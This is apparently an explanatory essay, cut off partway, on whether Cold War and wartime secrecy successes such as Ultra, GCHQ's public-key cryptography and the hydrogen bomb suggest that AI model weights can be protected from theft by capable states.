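# Why Cold War and wartime secrecy successes may not transfer to AI model weights

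## What is being compared when model weights are set beside old state secrets?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They encode the model's abilities, and a developer stores them as a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. Some companies publish their models' weights, while others keep them private, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a stolen copy would work as well for the thief as for the owner. Nobody knows whether a company could keep such a file from a determined state's intelligence service, and people often turn to history for an answer.

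The historical argument is roughly that governments have kept technical secrets from very capable opponents for years, even when the work involved whole factories, so a company with government help should be able to protect one file of model weights. The United States built the atomic bomb with some 130,000 people, and the wartime director of censorship called it the "best-kept single secret of the war", as History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* recounts. Work on stealth aircraft became secret in 1977. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the F-117 stealth fighter, described "the tightest security lid since the atomic bomb", and according to an account in War on the Rocks, a defense-policy outlet, the Air Force kept the B-2 bomber program even more secret.

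The essay *Situational Awareness* warns that American AI developers are careless with their secrets and argues that the most advanced AI should be guarded like the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. It cites as grounds for hope that some trading firms already keep valuable secrets and that governments know how to protect defense programs. It also reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model if it made the theft its top priority, unless something close to a government project guarded them. The careful version of the argument from past secrecy is therefore that enough effort could protect the weights. That argument still depends on a step its supporters tend to skip, which is showing that whatever protected the old secrets would also protect weights.

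### What weights are, and why a state would want them

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and they stop changing when training ends.

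*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND that gave the field much of its vocabulary, described the files of leading models as terabytes in size. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those prices are now out of date. The file is worth stealing because a model costs far more to make than to use.

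A developer also has training data, code and the model's architecture to protect, and these are exposed in different ways from the weights. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Code sits on many employees' machines. The architecture, which is the model's structure before training sets its numbers, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and RAND thought a thief might also work it out from the weights.

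Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how used to build models, are another kind of AI secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found them much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are several terabytes of numbers, far too much to dictate over the phone, but participants in the authors' workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard call.

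The two kinds of theft also benefit the thief in different ways. A weight file provides what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research needed. An insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can stay useful for several generations of models. The categories overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

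Model weights are much harder to guard because a developer can't lock them away while it is using the model. Running a trained model to produce answers, called *inference*, requires arithmetic on the weights for every fragment of every answer, so the weights have to be loaded on the machines doing the work. The largest models do not fit in the memory of a single chip, so an operator spreads each copy over several chips, and it runs many copies at once to serve many customers. RAND counted five settings in which a developer might have to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organization's premises.

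A state that stole a copy of a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it and without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. *Situational Awareness* argues that a rival that stole a model able to do AI research could also use it to speed up its own research and erase the owner's lead. The same essay concedes that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not have done China much good. Both claims can be right, because the value of a theft depends on what the model can do and how soon a better one replaces it.

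### How capable is the thief?

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC) and matched each class with a security level (SL) meant to stop it. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has all the protections of SL3 and more.

| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
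|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | SL4 |
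| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 |

Comparisons to the atomic bomb or the stealth bomber concern the bottom two rows, where RAND's definitions are worded more tentatively. RAND defined SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations of the top class. In 2024 it judged SL5 not yet achievable.

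The levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is still useful as a shared vocabulary, but its upper levels are based on informed opinion that nobody has tested in practice.

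In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He wrote that the companies' published security commitments fell well short of that goal. He also expected AI to strengthen attackers with modest resources, which is a reason to treat the dollar figures in the table as a ranking of attackers and not as current prices. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, has begun turning the top security level into requirements for data centers.

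### Three meanings of "kept secret"

Stories about well-kept secrets tend to lump together three outcomes. In one, the rival never learned there was a secret to look for. In another, the rival knew about the secret, tried to get it and failed. In the third, the rival got the secret but couldn't do much with it for years.

A distinction from legal theory helps describe what a rival doesn't know. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), which builds on the work of the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, separates deep secrets from shallow ones. Suppose your boss held a closed meeting about your performance last week. If you know about the meeting but not what people said there, the secret is shallow. If it has never occurred to you that there was a meeting, the secret is deep. The difference matters because the target of a shallow secret can decide whether to go looking, whereas no amount of vigilance or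 cleverness helps against a perfectly deep one.

Pozen had governments and their own citizens in mind, but the distinction also applies to rival states. The difference is that a citizen who learns that a secret exists can demand its disclosure, while a foreign intelligence service can assign a thousand people to obtain it.

*Existence secrecy* is protection that comes from the rival not knowing there is a secret to look for. *Content secrecy* is protection of the substance of a secret whose existence the rival knows or suspects. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction among its special access programs, which handle its most sensitive work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists, while the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is itself classified.

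Real cases often fall between the two. Pozen treats a secret's depth as a continuum that depends on how many and what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A rival that knows a country is working on stealth aircraft could direct its spies sensibly even with no idea what shape the aircraft will take.

If a rival obtains a secret but cannot use it, secrecy has failed and something else is protecting the technology. Often that is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea into the study of science, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history of atomic spying written with AI in mind, applies it to theft. Soviet spies passed on bomb designs with great success because a design can be written down. A senior researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing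 is much harder to steal.

Materials and machinery can delay a thief in the same way. The Soviet Union had the American plutonium bomb design well before it had a bomb, so it would be a mistake to count that delay as a success of American secrecy.

### Where weights differ

Three features of model weights each threaten one of these protections.

Model weights are a known target because AI developers announce their models, sell access to them and publish their test scores. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) described these developers as "strategic sites targeted by rival intelligence services" that governments still treat as ordinary businesses. A developer may be able to hide an unreleased model's existence for a while, but it cannot hide that it trains models, so a foreign service already knows which company to watch. Secrecy about a program's existence can therefore do little to protect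 weights, whatever it did for older programs.

Weights also copy perfectly. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) noted that anyone with unthrottled access could trivially copy even a terabyte-sized file. This threatens the protection that once came from the skill and materials needed to build a weapon. *Situational Awareness* asks the reader to imagine the Nazis receiving "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos." That exaggerates, because a thief still needs a great many chips to run a large model for many users. The contrast with atomic espionage still holds, though, because atomic spies carried off descriptions of a bomb, mostly on paper, and their country then had to build one, while someone who copies a weight file has the finished product.

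Weights are also in constant use. A bomber can fly while its blueprint stays in a safe, but a commercial model uses its weights all day to answer strangers over the internet. This undermines the isolation that helped protect the content of many older secrets. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could exploit the connection to extract its weights. He contrasted this with cryptographic keys, which a system can use 100 million times without revealing them, thanks to decades of trial and error. By this comparison, AI security is well behind cryptography, but a digital secret can in principle stay secret under heavy use.

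Some of the differences favor the defender. A photograph could have revealed the outline of the B-2, while several terabytes of weights take time to move and their theft is easier to notice. RAND added that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. Most people who worked on the atomic bomb needed more direct access to secret information than such an interface would allow.

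### Why the historical record is hard to read

The famous cases are famous because someone declared them successes, and some look less successful on closer inspection. The atomic bomb project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to a declassified official history described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). The historian Alex Wellerstein, cited by History News Network, thinks the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington before the bombing of Hiroshima. The man who called it the war's best-kept secret ran the Office of Censorship, so he was judging his own work.

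A deeper sampling problem distorts the record in both directions. If a rival stole a secret and never revealed the theft, historians may still count it as successfully kept. If a government has kept a secret so well that no outsider knows of it even now, it appears on no list. Nobody can say how large either group is, so we can't simply calculate a historical success rate and apply it to weights.

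Spying can take decades to become public. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, point out that until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies who had stolen atomic secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Four are now known, and the two historians uncovered the fourth, Oscar Seborer. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, an informant told the FBI about him in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union, but his story stayed in classified files for more than six decades.

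Cyber operations have the same problem. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a study of detected attacks will understate what states can do. The lack of reported weight thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. RAND did count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Those leaks are known because they were public, whereas a state that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to hide it. The lack of reports is not good evidence that thefts have happened, either. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen supposing that China already downloads everything American AI developers produce every night, but he presents this as his own assumption.

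It also matters whom a secret was kept from, since one rival may be shut out for decades while another learns it almost from the start. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that the bomb "is still regarded as the United States' best-kept secret" shortly after explaining that Soviet spies had infiltrated the project. Both statements can be true only because they concern different audiences. The same is true of Ultra, the British reading of enemy ciphers in the Second World War. Germany never discovered it, but a Soviet agent passed decrypts to Moscow.

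A developer protecting weights has to hold out against every capable service at once, and against repeated attempts by each. RAND's feasibility estimates apply to a single operation, and RAND warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 5 percent chance per attempt, 20 attempts give the attackers about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. These numbers are only an illustration, and real attempts are not independent, since a defender learns from the ones it catches. Still, RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

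A single case can still be informative if the records show who was looking for the secret, what they obtained and what stopped them. We can't learn any of this just from the fact that a secret was kept for thirty years.

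## What protected secrets the rival did not know existed?

During the Second World War, the Germans suspected more than once that the Allies were reading their ciphers, but they investigated and wrongly concluded that the Allies were not. The case is nevertheless the standard example of a secret that survived because the enemy never suspected it. Historians know the German side unusually well because the Allies questioned German cipher experts in 1945 and 1946 and captured some of their papers.

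### Ultra

Enigma was the cipher machine that German forces used for much of their radio traffic. Each keystroke sent a current through turning rotors and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, so the substitution changed with every letter typed. Anyone with the same machine and the day's settings could read the message. In the 1930s, Polish mathematicians learned to read Enigma without being given the settings. The British and Americans took over their work, greatly expanded it, and called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

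Thousands of people in Britain, the United States and the war theaters knew that the Allies were reading high-level German signals, but hardly any of them knew which radio links the codebreakers could read, by what method, or how quickly. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret study for the US National Security Agency (NSA), put the staff of the two main codebreaking centers at 13,000.

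After overrunning Poland in 1939, the Germans found their first proof that the Poles had been reading their messages. Captured Polish papers included decrypted German messages and pay records showing that two mathematics students had drawn exceptionally large salaries. But the Germans never learned how the Poles had decrypted the messages. The officers they questioned were too senior to explain the details, and the young mathematicians who could have explained them either escaped or were never interrogated.

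The Germans had to work out for themselves whether Enigma was breakable. They correctly saw that enciphering each message's setting twice at the start of the message was a weakness. They thought that exploiting it would take either a special deciphering machine or a long punched-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed anything so big, although the Poles had in fact built a special machine. In 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and raised the number of plugboard swaps from six to ten, and most of them then stopped worrying.

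The German naval command had more reason to worry in August 1943. For about a week, Allied forces turned up at every rendezvous the U-boats had arranged at sea. That month a German agent in the Navy Department in Washington also reported that the Allies were currently reading the U-boats' orders. The command conceded that someone had probably read its ciphers for a short time, but it attributed this to captured or betrayed cipher settings and preferred to explain its losses by radar and treason.

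German secrecy helped protect the Allied secret. According to Meyer, the naval command apparently never heard about the Polish evidence, and the armed forces' cipher bureau never heard about the agent in Washington, because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted who could know what. Nobody compared the two reports. In 1944 a young lieutenant, told to attack Enigma as an enemy would, showed within a few months that he could recover the settings from 50 letters of correctly guessed text. By the time the Germans ordered new rotors, it was too late to matter. An improved rotor had also been ready for production since February 1943, but the Germans kept putting off a decision because they still considered the machine secure.

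Allied security doctrine held that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success would destroy it. Meyer thought the Polish affair refuted this. The Germans had learned the essential fact, yet the success continued for five and a half years, though he thought it hung "by a very slender thread". It survived because the people who talked didn't know the details. Ultra was therefore only partly an existence secret, and for much of the war it was closer to a rumor that the Germans had no quick way to check.

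John Cairncross, a British official whom Soviet intelligence had recruited before the war, took a job at the British codebreaking center in 1942 and carried decrypts out to his handler. He was already inside when he found out what the center did, so the Soviet Union did not have to review evidence for signs of the codebreaking, as Germany did.

The British kept quiet about Ultra for almost three decades after 1945, while other countries went on using Enigma machines. Gustave Bertrand, who had run the French side of the work, published a book about it in 1973, and Frederick Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* told the story to English readers the following year. The thousands of people who kept quiet showed impressive discipline, but Moscow had known the secret since the war.

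### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s but did not disclose it until 1997. The technique lets two people who have never met and share no secret communicate securely over a line that anyone can tap. No known traitor leaked it and no enemy suspected it, but the secret lost most of its value anyway.

In the 1960s, every expert believed that two parties could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, who worked on secure communications for GCHQ, explained their reasoning in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. They thought that a recipient who knew nothing an eavesdropper didn't know could not read a message that the eavesdropper couldn't. The armed forces wanted relief from the burden of distributing huge quantities of secret keys, but Ellis wrote that there was "no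 incentive to look for something so clearly impossible."

Ellis changed his mind when he read an anonymous wartime report from the Bell telephone company. It proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. The scheme was impractical, but it showed that secret communication was possible without a key agreed in advance. Ellis saw that it worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. In bed one night, he asked himself whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and in a few minutes he proved that in principle it could. He wrote this up internally in January 1970.

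He had no practical method, and nobody at GCHQ found one for more than three years. In 1973 a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had been at the agency for about six weeks. Cocks had the outline of a solution overnight. He told Chalkdust, in *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, that he hadn't realized how many people had tried and failed.

In Cocks's scheme the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. The sender turns a message M into C = Mᴺ mod N, the remainder after dividing Mᴺ by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily recover M, but others have to factor N, and nobody knew a fast way to do that for large numbers. A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson found a second approach, which he later simplified. Two people agree openly on a number x and a large number q. One picks a secret a and sends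 xᵃ mod q, and the other picks a secret b and sends xᵇ mod q. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, mod q, so both get xᵃᵇ mod q, which they can use as a key.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working openly in the United States, published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method almost identical to Williamson's second. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the scheme now called RSA, which encrypts with C = Mᵉ mod N for a suitable e. Cocks's version is the special case where e = N. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the NSA's profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Diffie later accepted GCHQ's account of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

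GCHQ kept secret for 24 years that Cocks had found the method first, but others rediscovered it less than four years after he did. Cocks learned of the rediscovery from a copy of *Scientific American* that he happened to read over lunch.

GCHQ had got little out of its lead. It shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies but decided that the computers of the day made it too slow and expensive to use, a judgment Cocks thought correct. But Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ had never understood what it had. A military hierarchy can hand down keys, he argued, so the agency had little reason to think about strangers doing business with one another, and digital signatures didn't occur to it. He noted that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone, appeared only in the 1980s. Ellis seems to have agreed at least in part.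 When he met Diffie in 1982, he kept the secret but told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

The GCHQ case is weaker evidence that governments can keep technical secrets than its 24 years of secrecy suggest. There is no sign that a hostile service looked for the secret, and outsiders could discover it with pencil and paper. Hiding a secret's existence can prevent theft, but it doesn't stop others from having the same idea.

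Model weights are safer in this respect, because no one will independently rediscover several terabytes of particular numbers. A rival can train a different model with similar abilities, but it has to pay for the training.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is the reverse case, because the public knew about the weapon before anyone knew how to build it. Scientists and officials argued over it in late 1949, and the argument reached the newspapers. On January 31, 1950, President Truman publicly ordered work on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", although American scientists had no workable design. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, points out that speakers kept telling the public they were bound by secrecy, which convinced people that there was a secret before one existed.

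Their main idea was a design later called the Classical Super. An atomic bomb would ignite one end of a tube of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the fusion reaction would travel down the tube. Calculations in 1950 indicated it would fail. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a design that worked. An atomic bomb sits at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel until the fuel ignites. The United States tested the principle in November 1952, with an explosion equal to about ten million tons of TNT.

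Soviet intelligence had been asking about an American superbomb since the end of the war. Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee* says the directors of the Soviet atomic project sent the physicist Yakov Terletskii to ask Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the American project, whether reports of the weapon were true. Bohr was doubtful, but his answer did not reassure them. They had a much better source in Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos until June 1946 and gave them a very detailed account of the work up to then.

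Much of Fuchs's account to the Soviet Union concerned the Classical Super, which didn't work, and the Soviets ran their own program on that design. But Fuchs also described an igniter that he and John von Neumann had invented in 1946, which used radiation to compress fuel. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, considers it the prototype of the design that eventually succeeded. The Americans took about five years to recognize its significance, and did so only after Ulam approached the problem from another direction.

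Soviet designers took their own route to thermonuclear weapons. Their first, tested in August 1953, was the Sloika, named after a layered pastry. It wrapped layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a core and squeezed them with chemical explosives, which are too weak for a very large bomb. In January 1954, Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov proposed in a short memo that an atomic bomb squeeze the Sloika instead. The memo led to a two-stage weapon using radiation, much like the American one, which the Soviet Union tested in November 1955.

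Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, used Soviet documents to argue that the spies' information was of limited value and that neither Soviet weapon came from it. One of their better pieces of evidence is that Soviet scientists, even after building their own bombs, remained unsure whether the American ones worked on the same principle. They also note that the security services would have been glad to take the credit away from Sakharov, who became a famous dissident, but never did.

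Some writers still suspect a theft. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported a claim in a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman that a spy at Los Alamos gave the secret away. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating. American security did have lapses. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the new bomb on a train, according to the American Institute of Physics' *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared* (2019). The documentary evidence favors independent Soviet invention, but it can't rule out a hint that left no trace in the archives.

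In either case, the United States first tested the principle only three years before the Soviet Union did. The design stayed officially secret from the public until 1979, when Howard Morland, a journalist without extensive scientific training, worked out its main features from unclassified sources and interviews and published them after a court fight. By then, most countries able to use the information already had the bomb. Wellerstein observes that anyone else would still have needed fission weapons, materials, skilled people and a large nuclear industry.

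### What a rival gains from knowing

An intelligence service can't send an agent after a secret it has never thought of, because it has to tell its people what to ask, whom to recruit and which buildings to watch. Once Soviet officials had heard of a superbomb, Terletskii could ask Bohr about it. Cairncross is a partial exception, because a spy already in the right building may pass on secrets his service didn't know to ask for.

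Knowing that something is possible also helps a rival's own researchers. Ellis learned from the Bell report that the obvious proof of impossibility was wrong, and that was enough to start him looking, even though the report contained nothing useful about how to encrypt a message. The head of the American atomic bomb project censored newspapers partly because he feared that German scientists would likewise work faster if they knew how large the project was.

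A search for a secret is worth making when *q* × *s* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the probability the rival assigns to the secret existing, *s* is the probability that the search obtains it if it does exist, *V* is the value of obtaining it, and *C* is the cost of the search. For example, a search that costs $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of obtaining a secret worth $1 billion is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the secret is more than 20 percent likely to exist. Existence secrecy keeps *q* low but does not reduce *s*, so a secret that relied on it alone has no protection once the rival learns that it exists.

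For model weights, which are a known target, *q* is 1.

### When states choose to reveal

States often choose to let rivals know that a secret exists. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied "clandestine capabilities", military abilities that may stop working once an opponent learns of them. A new tank still works after the enemy hears about it, but a method of tracking submarines may not. In the 1960s the United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. A spy ring revealed the capability, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

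A state can't deter an adversary with a capability it keeps hidden. Green and Long (2017) take the title of *Invisible Doomsday Machines* from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter any attack but doesn't tell anyone about it. They propose that policymakers consider how unique a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. A state should hide a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, such as an alleged American program to disrupt Soviet military command systems, which depended on flaws the Soviet Union could probably have fixed. It can reveal one that is replaceable and that the adversary will be slow to counter. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Other methods could replace that kind of interception, and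 the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

Green and Long developed the same two variables into a theory of long peacetime rivalries in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). They think revealing is worthwhile in such rivalries more often than most scholars had supposed. The theory held up when they tested it on the history of Cold War submarine tracking, but that is a single extended case and the one they know best, so the theory is better treated as a useful way of sorting the incentives than as a law.

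A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommended this and added that a weapon kept entirely secret may perform badly because nobody gets to practice with it. Stealth aircraft are the best-known example. According to Green and Long, in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that stealth worked while feeding it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system able to counter stealth.

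A model is more like the tank. It works equally well whether or not Beijing knows about it, so its owner has no operational reason to hide it and strong commercial reasons to advertise it. At the start of September 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared to sell shares to the public, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company also said the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The warning was responsible, but any intelligence service could learn from it which model's weights to steal.

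### What a developer can still hide

A developer can keep a model secret between the end of training and its announcement, because only staff and chosen testers need to know how good it is. This is probably the strongest form of existence secrecy left to AI companies. *Conceal or Reveal?* suggests that a company should say nothing if its model is far ahead of all others and a rival who learned of it would try to steal it or race to match it.

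But it hides less than it seems to. A foreign service that already watches the company can tell its agents to find the best model in the building without knowing what anyone calls it. The service may not know, however, whether the new model is a small improvement or an enormous one. In the terms used above, the developer has lost control of *q* but still has some control over *V*. If the rival thinks the hidden model is unremarkable, it may leave its best people on other targets.

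Hiding a model's existence could matter a good deal for a few months. The secret gets harder to keep as more people use the model, and a company will want many of its own staff to use a very capable one. Thousands of people kept quiet about Ultra, but that was in wartime, under threat of prosecution, and the Soviet Union found out anyway. A company that hides its best model also gives up the revenue from selling it.

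A developer can also keep locations secret. The public may know where a company's data centers are without knowing which machines hold which model, where the backups are, or which employees have access to them. Part of Ultra stayed secret in a similar way. The Germans heard from several sources that the Allies were reading Enigma, but those sources couldn't supply the details. If a developer limits such knowledge to a few employees, a careless or disloyal employee is less likely to have much to reveal.

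The comparison fails once an intruder is inside the network. No German could learn the codebreakers' methods by breaking into a German radio. But the software that runs a model has to find the weights every time it starts, so the system must store their location somewhere, and an intruder who controls that software can use it to find the file. Hiding the location slows him down and gives the defender more chances to notice him, but he can still reach the weights.

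#### Decoys and the cost of checking

Suppose a developer stores its real weight file among nine fakes that look identical. A thief who can take only one file has a one in ten chance of getting the real one. Similar deception has a long history in war, where an enemy often obtains the true plan along with several false ones and can't tell them apart. Decoys protect a secret much better when they look like the true version and each version is slow and expensive to test.

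Fuchs's account of the Classical Super was an accidental decoy. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, argued in 1952 that anything Fuchs had passed on would be irrelevant at best and completely misleading at worst. The Americans had believed in the design themselves for years, and only long calculations, some of them run on one of the first electronic computers, showed them that it failed. A Soviet physicist reading the stolen account had no easier way to find out. False information about stealth was also hard to check, because an engineer who doubted a claimed shape or coating had to build something and test it with radar.

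A stolen model is comparatively easy to check. The thief loads the file onto suitable chips, asks the model some hard questions and sees whether the answers are any good. If the model is on public sale, he can put the same questions to the genuine one and compare. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a parallel point about checking a new attack on a digital signature scheme in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Subtler results took expert judgment to check, but this attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so its discoverers could just send the code to anyone who doubted them.

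A decoy that answers as well as the real model is just as useful, so planting one would give the thief what he came for. A developer could try to make a decoy that performs well on ordinary questions and fails in some way the thief won't test for, but the thief has months to find the fault, and even a faulty model may be worth having. Decoys would work better for an unreleased model, because the thief has no genuine version to compare them with and may not know how well the model should perform.

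The thief may also be able to avoid guessing. If he can see which file the company's machines load to serve customers, he knows which one is real. So decoys are more convincing among backups and idle models than on machines in daily use.

Fake files are still worth planting, mainly as alarms. No employee has any reason to open one, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Fake files also waste a thief's time if he has to move several terabytes before he can test them. And a developer could use false research notes to protect its algorithmic insights, much as the United States protected stealth, because a rival might have to pay for a large training run to find out that a described technique doesn't work. The developer would have to keep its own researchers from believing the notes, which is a real burden in a company where people share results freely.

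### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Two AI companies faced the choice between concealing and revealing a secret in December 2026, and they revealed part of it. On December 2 three US government bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

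Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

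Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to use.

The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, which reverses part of Green and Long's reasoning. A military planner hides a capability so that the other side won't fix the flaw, but the companies want everyone to fix it by moving to newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Nobody will hurry to move without being told there is a problem, so the companies had to reveal that the weaknesses exist. They hid the method because an attacker could use it before the move is complete.

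Revealing part of a secret has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Other codebreakers also learned from the announcement, as Ellis did from the Bell report, that there is something to find. They now know that it lies in the mathematics and not in faulty software, that the newer standards don't share it, and that AI models found it twice. Withholding the dates makes sense because a rival who knew how long the search took could judge how much effort to put into its own. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs."

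Nobody can yet tell how long the method will stay secret. It is a piece of mathematics, so someone who understands it could leak it from memory, and a rival might find it independently, as Diffie and Hellman did with public-key cryptography. The announcement also gives foreign services another way to get it, because a thief who stole the weights of a model that found the weaknesses might be able to have it find them again. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had both restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

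## Why did stolen weapon designs still take years to copy?

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union still did not explode a copy until August 1949. States that later obtained foreign weapon designs faced similar delays, including one that stole about fifty terabytes of data.

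### How the Soviet Union got the design

The United States hid the Manhattan Project, its wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, from Germany and Japan, but the secret was easy to keep from Germany. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, that the Germans decided against a comparable project in about October 1941, the month President Roosevelt first approved the American one. The Americans wrongly thought they were in a race. Germany had little reason to steal plans for a weapon it had decided not to build.

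The Soviet Union was a much harder test of secrecy. Its intelligence service had learned of Western atomic research by September 1941, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worried a good deal that Congress would discover the project's cost, and he said after the war that his security staff had concentrated on careless talk rather than disloyalty. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago, according to the official history described by the Federation of American Scientists.

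The same investigators handled about 100 suspected espionage cases but missed the most important spies. The FBI and Army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and had a poor relationship. The project also needed the best physicists, and quite a few of them sympathized with the Soviet Union.

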